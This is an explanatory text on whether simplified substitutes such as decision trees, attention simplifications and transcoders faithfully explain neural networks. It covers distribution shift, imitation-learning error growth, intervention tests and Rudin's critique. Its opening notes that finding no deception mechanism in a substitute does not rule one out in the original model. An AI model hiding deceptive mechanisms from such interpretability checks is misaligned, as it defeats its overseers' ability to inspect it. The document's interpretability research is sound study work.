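Some uses also depend on inputs that are missing from the data. People often want to understand a network to predict what it will do in a new situation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, discusses researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a simplified substitute. Those researchers can't conclude that the original has none. Attackers can also choose inputs that the test data don't contain. Hada and colleagues mention automatic decisions on medical insurance claims as a likely target for manipulation.

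### When two features stop moving together

Suppose a module outputs "9" when z₁ + 2z₂ ≥ 4 and "4" otherwise, and z₂ is exactly half of z₁ in every image collected so far. On those images z₁ + 2z₂ equals 2z₁, so the module outputs "9" whenever z₁ ≥ 2. A tree that only tests whether z₁ ≥ 2 agrees with the module on all of those images, however many there are.

Then a new scanner changes the images, and z₂ no longer follows z₁:

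| Input (z₁, z₂) | Source | z₁ + 2z₂ | Module | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | old images | 2 | "4" | "4" |
| (3, 1.5) | old images | 6 | "9" | "9" |
| (3, 0) | new scanner | 3 | "4" | "9" |
| (1, 2) | new scanner | 5 | "9" | "4" |

If the two features now vary independently, with z₁ distributed uniformly between 0 and 4 and z₂ between 0 and 2, the disagreement rate rises from zero to 25%. The old images contain no information about which of the two features the module uses, so no statistical test on them could have revealed the problem.

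The sparsity penalty makes such a tree more likely. On the old images, the weights w₁ and w₂ affect a test's result only through w₁ + w₂/2. The weights (1, 2) and (2, 0) give the same results, but their L1 norms are 3 and 2, so TAO's penalty favours the second test, which does not use z₂. Real features are also likely to be correlated, since neighbouring neurons in a convolutional layer receive overlapping patches of the image.

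### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). Their substitutes were simplified attention heads instead of trees. In an attention head, each token has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key, and a token attends most to the tokens whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications:

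- **Fewer dimensions:** keep only the directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
- **Clustering:** replace each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical ones.
- **One-hot attention:** give all the attention to the single best match.

They calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention requires no data.

The main task was to predict closing brackets in sequences such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. The original two-layer transformer was perfect on new sequences with familiar bracket patterns and nearly perfect on unfamiliar patterns. Its accuracy was about 75% on sequences with deeper nesting than in training.

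When Friedman and colleagues reduced the queries and keys from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but often differed on unfamiliar ones. The remaining dimensions kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not the finer distinctions that the original needed on harder sequences. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the network had learned.

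One-hot attention produced the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. On those sequences, the original often gave most of its attention to the right bracket but too much to others, and one-hot attention corrected this by putting all the attention on the bracket with the most weight. The simplified model was still wrong as an explanation of the original, because it didn't reproduce the original's mistakes.

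The gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also appeared in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Reducing the dimensions of one attention head at a time produced simplified models that agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For one head that helps to copy earlier words, agreement on repeated words was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages.

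Not every shift caused a gap. Java code with deeper nesting caused none, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket. Transformers that translate instructions into commands also showed no gap when they had to use a familiar verb in new combinations, and only a small one when the outputs were longer than in training.

These were small models, and the results don't show how large the gap would be for a tree. But a sparse tree has the same weakness as the versions with fewer dimensions, because the fitting data determine which information it keeps. The published error rates for the VGG16 and LeNet trees all come from the same image collections as the training data, so they can't be used to measure such a gap. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán do report an encouraging result on an altered image, but they describe only one. Both the network and the tree mistook an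 oddly shaped bag for a shoe, and both classified it correctly after the researchers drew in the missing corner.

Later work has found the same problem in other substitutes and begun to measure it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses classifiers that fail under distribution shift even though their inputs come from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a few active features. The paper's explanation is the same as for the two-feature example, that the training data did not determine which features should carry over to new inputs.

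Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Both rebuild activations from a fixed set of directions learned on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the network's largest activations can lie along other directions. Lim and colleagues define the gap as the distance between the two sets of main directions. If the substitute's directions match the network's on familiar inputs, then

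gap ≤ (2/γ) · ‖M_new − M_old‖.

In this formula, M is a matrix of the average product of every pair of activations, and γ measures how clearly the main directions stand out on the old inputs. Both can be calculated without labels.

They then realigned the directions using about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new inputs. In one test, they put a transcoder into GPT-2 Small and ran the model on prompts designed to induce false statements. The transcoder changed the model's loss by 0.047 before the repair and by 0.0014 afterwards. A tree has no such directions to realign, and the formula does not bound the tree's disagreement rate. But an engineer can use the change in M as a warning and refit the tree to new inputs labelled with the module's outputs.

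### When outputs affect later inputs

A controller's output affects its later inputs, whereas an image classifier's answer usually has no effect on the next image. If a tree imitates a network that steers a car, one slightly wrong turn can take the car closer to the edge of the road than the network ever drove. The training data contain no such positions, so the tree is more likely to make another mistake there and steer the car even further from the positions it was trained on.

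Suppose the tree chooses a different action from the network with probability ε at each step as long as it has made no mistake, and never recovers after its first one. A mistake at step t of T spoils T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.1%, this is about 5 steps out of 100 and about 20 out of 200. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

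*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general bound of T²ε on the extra loss when the loss at each step is at most 1. This is about twice the figure above because ε is an average over the steps, and the mistakes could all come at the start, where they do the most damage. Growth with the square of T is the worst case, which some problems reach.

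Ross and colleagues avoid it with an algorithm called DAgger. It runs the student, records the action the teacher would take in each state the student reaches, adds these examples to the training data and trains the student again. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the teacher acts from then on, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the student's own states. This bound grows only linearly with T if u stays small, but u can be as large as T if the teacher cannot recover from a mistake.

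Growth can be linear rather than quadratic even without such feedback. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* for a student trained with a logarithmic loss and a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state. Their main results assume that the student can represent the teacher exactly, which a small tree usually can't. Rohatgi and Block (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when this assumption fails, methods that train the student one step at a time can be less accurate than the best available student by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence.

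Errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic student grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system itself dampens disturbances. This result doesn't apply directly to a tree with constant leaves, because its output jumps from one value to another. But if the system amplifies disturbances, exponential growth can be unavoidable for every student that learns only from recordings of the teacher, including a tree.

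### Training on the states the tree visits

VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, adapts DAgger to decision trees. They introduced it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). (Bastani also co-developed the active-sampling method for axis-aligned trees described earlier.) VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the network in the environment and record each state and the network's action.
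2. Draw a training set from the recorded states, favouring those in which a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a tree to this set with CART.
4. Run the tree, record the states it reaches, label them with the network's actions and add them to the earlier records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that performs best in validation.

In step 2, a state's weight is the network's estimate of the total future reward for the best action minus its estimate for the worst. In the video game Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball, the choice of action hardly matters while the ball is far away. The estimates for three actions might then be 10, 10 and 9.9, for a weight of 0.1. Just before the ball passes the paddle, they might be 10, 2 and 2, for a weight of 8, so VIPER would draw this state 80 times as often as the first.

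Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem that shows why the weights can matter. In it, a student that takes the network's action at every step except a decisive one gets no reward, while a student that takes a different action at almost every step gets nearly the maximum reward. VIPER is therefore designed to produce a tree with high reward rather than a low disagreement rate, and a tree that scores as well as the network may not be functionally equivalent to it. An engineer who wants a faithful copy can omit the weights, which leaves plain DAgger.

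| Task | Tree nodes | Tree reward | Network reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, while the network played from the screen. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER needed.

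*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

### Shifted test sets

The simplest check is to measure the disagreement rate on inputs that differ from the training data in a known way. Researchers have built many such test sets for image classifiers. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected version of ImageNet, CIFAR-10C adds effects such as fog and snow to small photographs, and WILDS includes satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. An engineer can also use unlabelled images from where the system will run.

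An engineer has to measure a tree's disagreement with a network directly on the shifted data, because the rate on familiar data may not predict it. For pairs of neural networks, it often does. Baek and colleagues compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts and found that, after a rescaling, agreement on the shifted data was often a linear function of agreement on the familiar data. The line was almost the same as the one relating accuracy on the two sets of data. But the two lines did not match for other kinds of model, such as random forests, and the study compared only models of the same kind, not trees with networks.

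*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, recommends testing with shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. In the two-feature example, adding fog that weakens both features equally would reveal nothing, because z₂ would still be half of z₁. The test has to include images in which one feature changes without the other.

### Searching for disagreements

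Instead of waiting for disagreements to turn up, an engineer can search for them near the tree's boundaries. Bastani and colleagues calculate how far an input is from the nearest point where the tree would answer differently. For an input z and a leaf with another label, the distance is

min over z′ in the leaf's region of maxᵢ |z′ᵢ − zᵢ|,

which is the smallest change that reaches the leaf if every feature may move by up to that amount. The region has flat sides, so standard linear programming solves this quickly. It took under three seconds per input for the Pong tree with 769 nodes. The method also works for oblique trees, because their tests are linear.

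They used the distance to measure how robust the tree was, but it can also help find inputs on which the tree and the module disagree. In the two-feature example, both models label the input (2.5, 1.25) "9". The tree's answer changes when z₁ falls below 2. At (1.99, 1.25) the tree outputs "4", but the module still outputs "9" because z₁ + 2z₂ is 4.49.

A disagreement found this way matters only if F can produce that feature vector. To check, the engineer can adjust an image's pixels by gradient descent until F(x) passes every test on the path to a leaf and the module's label differs from the leaf's. The tree's answer has no useful gradient, but the weighted sum w·F(x) + b in each test does. If the image looks like noise, ordinary users are unlikely to encounter it, though an attacker could still use it.

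When the rules of the environment are known, a solver can search every case. The simplified Pong tree had a perfect score in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used the solver Z3 to check whether it could ever lose. Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. After they either added one test at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

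Most searches aren't exhaustive, so finding no disagreements does little to prove that none exist. The number found also doesn't indicate how common disagreements are, because the search looks for them on purpose. The inputs where the tree and the module disagree are still useful for refitting the tree with the module's answers, provided that the engineer then tests the new tree on fresh inputs.

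### Falling back on the original module

An engineer can also keep the original module and use it whenever a feature vector looks unlike those the tree was fitted to. In the two-feature example, z₂ − z₁/2 is zero for every old image, so a rule that uses the module when this difference is above 0.1 or below −0.1 would send both (3, 0) and (1, 2) to it. With hundreds of features, the engineer can measure how far z lies from the directions in which the training features vary, and set the limit so that, for example, 1% of familiar held-out inputs go to the module.

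The check has to cover all the features, including those the tree ignores. A check on z₁ alone would miss the problem, because values of 1 and 3 are both common in the old images. Even a check on all the features can miss unfamiliar inputs that stay within the limit, so it also helps to run the module on a random sample of the inputs that pass and compare its outputs with the tree's. For a system that handles a million images a day, a 1% sample gives 10,000 comparisons, enough to detect a rising disagreement rate quickly.

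With this arrangement, the engineer has to store the module as well as the tree, and there is no readable explanation for how the module handles the inputs sent to it. The answers may still be wrong, since the network may be just as unreliable as the tree on unfamiliar inputs.

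## Whether the tree explains the network

When a sparse tree matches a module, it is natural to reason as follows:

1. The tree and the module give the same answers.
2. The tree's answers depend on certain features.
3. The module's answers therefore depend on those features too.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose two neurons in F have identical weights and receive the same patch of the image, so z₁ = z₂ for every image. The module outputs "9" when z₁ ≥ 2 and "4" otherwise, without using z₂. A tree that tests whether z₂ ≥ 2 always gives the same answer as the module, but it depends on the wrong neuron. Unfamiliar images exposed the tree's mistake in the earlier example with the new scanner, but no image can do so here, because F always produces two equal numbers. Nothing in TAO favors the right neuron either, because the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) give the same sum on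 every image and have the same L1 norm.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. It then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A substitute model can use race to predict the scores well even if the original never uses it.

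### Checking the tree's features in the original network

Hada and colleagues call it a fair criticism that interpreting a mimic is not the same as interpreting the original network. They write that if the tree relies strongly on a feature to recognise a class, it is risky, though tempting, to conclude that the network does the same.

They respond by testing the tree's features by intervention, which means deliberately changing the network's internal activations. They use the tree to predict how a change will affect the network's answers, then make the change in the original network and check the prediction.

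Two such edits to the duplicated neurons can distinguish four modules that give the same answer on every image. The table shows each module's answer for an image with features (3, 3), before and after setting one of the features to zero.

| The module outputs "9" when | (3, 3) | z₁ set to zero: (0, 3) | z₂ set to zero: (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ ≥ 2 | "9" | "9" | "4" |
| z₁ ≥ 2 | "9" | "4" | "9" |
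| z₁ + z₂ ≥ 4 | "9" | "4" | "4" |
| z₁ ≥ 2 or z₂ ≥ 2 | "9" | "9" | "9" |

A tree that tests z₂ ≥ 2 predicts "9" after the first edit and "4" after the second. Only the module that depends solely on z₂ matches both predictions.

### Finding the features to edit

For a node with many features, the signs of the weights determine the edit. For example, a node with weights w = (2, −3, 0, 1) and zero bias sends an input z right if w·z ≥ 0 and left otherwise. For z = (1, 2, 5, 0.5), the sum is 2 − 6 + 0 + 0.5 = −3.5, so the input goes left.

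Setting every feature with a negative weight to zero sends the input right. Here only z₂ has a negative weight, and setting it to zero makes the sum 2.5. The same edit works for every input because ReLU outputs are never negative, so 2z₁ + z₄ can't be either.

To send every input left, we can set z₁ and z₄ to zero instead. The sum is then −3z₂, or −6 for this input. The value of z₃ doesn't matter because its weight is zero. If z₂ is zero, the sum is zero and the input still goes right, so Hada and colleagues also add a small positive amount to the features with negative weights. Adding 0.1 to z₂ would then make the sum −0.3.

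The guarantee depends on the bias, which is zero at every node of the tree that Hada and colleagues used for their edits. With a bias of −1, an input with small z₁ and z₄ could still go left after the edit meant to send it right.

To force a class, they apply this procedure to every node on the path from the root to that class's leaf, and set a feature to zero if any of those nodes requires it. To suppress a class, they edit only the node directly above its leaf, to send inputs down its other branch. If two classes have leaves directly under the same node, editing that node should turn one class into the other.

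Hada and colleagues edit the features to force the tree to predict a chosen class, then pass the edited features to the network's original fully connected layers. Testing the edits on the tree would prove nothing, because they are designed to work there.

### What transferred to the network

| Edit | Effect predicted from the tree | Effect on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the 1,366 features the tree uses | No change | Almost no change |
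| Force one class | Every image gets that class | Worked for all 16 classes |
| Turn one class into its neighbour | Only images of that class change | Mostly worked, but some of these images went to a third class and a few images of other classes changed |
| Suppress one class | No image gets that class | Worked better for some classes than for others, and some images kept the label |

Keeping only the tree's features means setting the other 83% to zero. Forcing a class depended on about 200 of the 8,192 features in VGG16 and about 40 of the 800 in LeNet. The results for LeNet followed the same pattern. Hada and colleagues ran the edits on all training and test images, but they again show the results only as colour-coded matrices, which can make a few per cent of changed answers hard to see.

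The forcing edits failed when the neurons were chosen using either of two other mimics of VGG16, a CART tree and a sparse linear classifier. The CART tree's failure is unsurprising given its high error. But with the linear classifier, the edits failed for every class, although its test error was only about two percentage points above the oblique tree's. A mimic can therefore come fairly close to the network's error rate and still fail to identify neurons that control the network's answers.

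Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tried similar edits on their Fashion MNIST network. In six examples, they kept features that certain nodes of their trees use and set the others to zero. The network could then recognise only some classes.

One possible reason for the weaker suppression results is that VGG16 has spare features for some classes, like the module in the bottom row of the table above. That module outputs "9" if either feature is large enough, so keeping only z₂ preserves its answer, but removing z₂ doesn't change the answer either. Similarly, OthelloGPT often still predicted a move after losing neurons that supported it. Another possible reason is that the edit lowers the class's score, but not enough for another class to overtake it.

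Hada and colleagues conclude that the 83% of features outside the tree are practically redundant. Their result shows that the network can classify most images without these features, but not that it doesn't use them when they are present. A useful further test would be to remove the tree's features and keep only the other 6,826. If the network still classified most images correctly, the tree's features would be only one of several sufficient sets.

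### When an edit creates an impossible input

No image produces the features (3, 0) if the two neurons are duplicates. The module's response to them may therefore come from a part of it that never affects a real image. Suppose the module has a hidden neuron h = ReLU(z₁ − z₂ − 1) and outputs "9" when

z₁ − 2 − 10h ≥ 0.

On every real image z₁ = z₂, so h is zero and the answer depends only on the size of z₁. But setting z₂ to zero in (3, 3) makes h = 2 and the score −19, so the answer changes to "4". Someone who saw only this edit would conclude that the module relies on z₂ to recognise a nine.

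The edits to VGG16 change many features at once, so the edited features are probably far from anything that F produces. Forcing a class is the least informative edit. Hada and colleagues point out that replacing all the features with one fixed vector would also send every input to the chosen leaf. This would work in the network too if the vector came from a photograph that the network classifies correctly, but it would not show which features matter. However, the linear classifier's edits failed, which shows that not every plausible choice of neurons can force a class.

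*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends a more natural kind of edit, the interchange intervention, which copies activations from one real input into another. For example, an engineer could take the features that a node uses to separate huskies from wolves and copy their values from a photograph of a wolf into the feature vector of a husky. The tree then predicts "wolf", and the engineer checks whether the network does too. Each value comes from a real photograph, but F may never produce that combination.

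Editing the image avoids even that problem, because F then computes all the features itself. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán drew the missing corner on the bag that both models had mistaken for a shoe. They chose the corner because the tree's test for separating bags from sneakers depends mostly on neurons that receive that part of the image. Their experiment is good evidence that the network also uses the corner, but only for one picture.

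None of these edits tests whether the network makes decisions in the same order as the tree. The VGG16 tree with one leaf per class splits the images into groups that mostly share a background before it separates individual classes. The network's last layer computes all 16 scores in parallel, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the network first decides between land and sea. The tree does suggest that backgrounds influence the network. Hada and colleagues give a bald eagle standing on a road as an image the network might misclassify, and running the network on a set of such photographs would test this influence directly.

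### Different trees that fit about equally well

If several trees match the module about equally well but use different features, they can't all be complete accounts of how it works. Hada and colleagues' two most accurate trees for VGG16 differ by about nine mistakes on the 3,200 test images. One uses 4,423 features and the other 1,366, so the first uses at least 3,057 features that the second doesn't.

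The Fashion MNIST trees of Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also differ in their first test. The root of their best tree splits the 60,000 training images into groups of 34,274 and 25,726. Another tree, with a test error of 12.4%, splits them almost evenly at its root, so the two roots must group at least 3,000 of the images differently.

Hada and colleagues ran five random restarts on VGG16 and got very similar errors and edits. They concede that training could still lead to very different trees, for example because many features are correlated, but argue that this wouldn't undermine their edits, which they tested in the network itself. The edits do show that certain neurons can control the answer, whichever tree led to them, but they don't show that other neurons couldn't do the same. All five restarts used the same trained VGG16, and Hada and colleagues did not examine whether retraining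 the network would change the features and the tree.

Other research varies the data instead of the starting tree. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, study axis-aligned trees trained on randomly generated inputs labeled by a fixed teacher. They prove that the test at a node converges to the best one as the number of inputs grows, if a single best test exists, the inputs are spread evenly over the space, and the algorithm chooses each test greedily.

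With finite data, errors accumulate from the root down. A slightly different threshold at the root changes which inputs reach the nodes below, which changes their thresholds and can change which features they test. Lu and Lee therefore repeat the choice at each node with fresh inputs, then use the feature chosen most often and its most frequent threshold. They recommend evenly spread inputs for problems with fewer than about 20 continuous variables, far fewer than the 800 features of LeNet.

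Lu and Lee consider it reasonable to choose either of two tests that are exactly equally good, which is true for prediction but not for explaining a module. With the duplicated neurons, z₁ ≥ 2 and z₂ ≥ 2 are equally good tests on every image, but only one uses the right neuron.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues measure stability with the Rand index in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023). The index is the share of all pairs of inputs on which two trees agree, meaning that both trees put the pair in the same leaf or both separate it. Suppose one tree groups four inputs as {A, B} and {C, D}, and another as {A, B, C} and {D}. They agree on the pairs AB, AD and BD but not on AC, BC and CD, so the index is 3/6 = 0.5.

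The Rand index compares how trees group inputs, not which features they use to do so. A tree that tests z₁ ≥ 2 and a tree that tests z₂ ≥ 2 have a perfect Rand index of 1, because the two neurons are duplicates. For a module inside a network, an engineer should also compare which features the trees use. Even complete stability doesn't show that a tree is right, since an algorithm that always breaks ties in favour of z₂ would produce the same wrong tree every time.

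### Explaining the hybrid and explaining the original

These doubts largely disappear if the hybrid replaces the original network. The tree then computes the answer, so the tests on an input's path are exactly the steps that led from z to the answer. Another tree that would have fitted as well doesn't matter, because it isn't in use. The explanation also holds for unfamiliar images and edited activations, where the tree and the old module might disagree.

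The features still need interpreting. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán trace each neuron in a test back to the area of the image it receives input from, then add up these areas, weighting each by the size of its neuron's weight. For the test that separates trousers from T-shirts, the resulting map highlights the gap between the legs. They consider these maps more objective than saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced a network's answer.

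Rudin objects that saliency maps show which part of an image a network uses but don't explain what the network does with that part. In Rudin's example, the maps for why a picture might show a husky and why it might show a flute look essentially the same. The objection partly applies to Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's maps, which show the area a test uses but not the pattern the neurons detect there. Rudin also cites the rule of thumb that people can handle at most about seven items at once, give or take two, but the sparsest test in Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's best tree combines 32 features.

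If the original network stays in use, the tree is only evidence about it. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán write that the hybrid's explainability "transfers" to the original network because the tree represents the module well. Later they more carefully describe their findings as guaranteed for the hybrid and empirically verified for the original. The difference matters to someone whose insurance claim is rejected. If the hybrid made the decision, the tree shows exactly which tests led from the features to the rejection, but if the original network made it, the tree provides only a hypothesis about the reason.

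### Rudin's case for using the interpretable model

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use an interpretable model from the start instead of explaining a black box with a second model. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't rely on it if they don't know which cases it gets wrong. Even near-perfect agreement doesn't explain the original if the two models use different features, as in the COMPAS dispute. Adding an explanation model also gives engineers two models to debug instead of one.

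Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

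A small tree can compute exactly the same function as a larger module, as the toy tree with the test z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0 does, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong when applied to functions alone. In such cases Rudin advises using the tree, and the hybrid does this for the last part of the network. But the first part remains a black box, and none of the image-classifying hybrids is as accurate as its original network, so Rudin's proposed ban would not require replacing the network with the hybrid.

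An engineer can easily reduce the 10% problem by running both the tree and the network on every input and showing the tree's path only when their answers agree. This removes explanations that lead to a different answer from the network's, but not those that reach the same answer through features the network doesn't use.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin by comparing explanations of complex models to scientific models. A completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as hard to understand as the model, so any useful explanation has to simplify. Scientific models also simplify, and they still help people understand the world. An interpretable model simplifies the world too, so accepting one while rejecting every simplified explanation of a network would be inconsistent.

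*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that some critics call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that offers only "ersatz" understanding. It also reports that these explanations can have their own biases, which may make a medical system's biases harder to detect.

The comparison with science supports tested explanations. Scientists trust a simplified model of a gas because it correctly predicts what happens when they heat or compress a real gas. Hada and colleagues' edits are a test of this kind, and agreement on ordinary images is a weaker one. The comparison is also less suited to a person who wants to know the reason for one decision than to a researcher who wants to understand the network in general, because a simplification that is usually right may be wrong about that one decision.

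### The proxy fidelity problem

The "proxy fidelity problem", as *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it, is the question of whether a readable substitute has the same mechanism as the network it imitates. The question has become pressing because researchers now study language models through such substitutes. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), for example, replaces a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers, and then traces how the features influence one another.

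Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss an experiment that used this method. Researchers asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the substitute, a feature for Texas became active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept this as the best kind of test available, but say it only reduces the problem, because the features the researchers changed still belong to the substitute.

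A tree that replaces a module has an advantage as an explanation because it receives the same input z as the module, so its features are the network's own neurons. Only the weights and the order of the tests are specific to the tree. But nothing in the tree corresponds to the module's hidden layers, so it can't explain the steps between the module's input and output.

Even when a substitute has intermediate steps, they can differ from the original network's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small logical model whose workings are known. If the original first combines a and b into c, and then combines c with d, the transcoder may compute the same result directly from a, b and d, leaving c out of the explanation.

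One proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as penalising differences between the substitute's derivatives and the original's. A 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how neural networks work internally, explores the idea in a toy model and calls its results very preliminary.

Comparing derivatives would reveal the error with the duplicated neurons. The module depends on the score z₁ − 2, whose derivatives with respect to z₁ and z₂ are 1 and 0, while the tree uses z₂ − 2, whose derivatives are 0 and 1. A hard tree's output has no useful gradient, so an engineer would have to use the gradient of the weighted sum inside a test. At a node that separates "4" from "9", the engineer could take images near the boundary and compare the direction of the weight vector w with the gradient of the module's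 score for "9" minus its score for "4".

The way engineers choose a substitute may add to the problem. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that selecting explanations only for small size and good performance can produce misleading ones. Hada and colleagues chose their tree by similar criteria. An engineer with several trees could instead choose the one that best predicts how the original network responds to edits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes further and suggests training substitutes directly on interchange interventions. Either way, the final test needs new edits, because a substitute tends to score better on the edits used to choose or train it.
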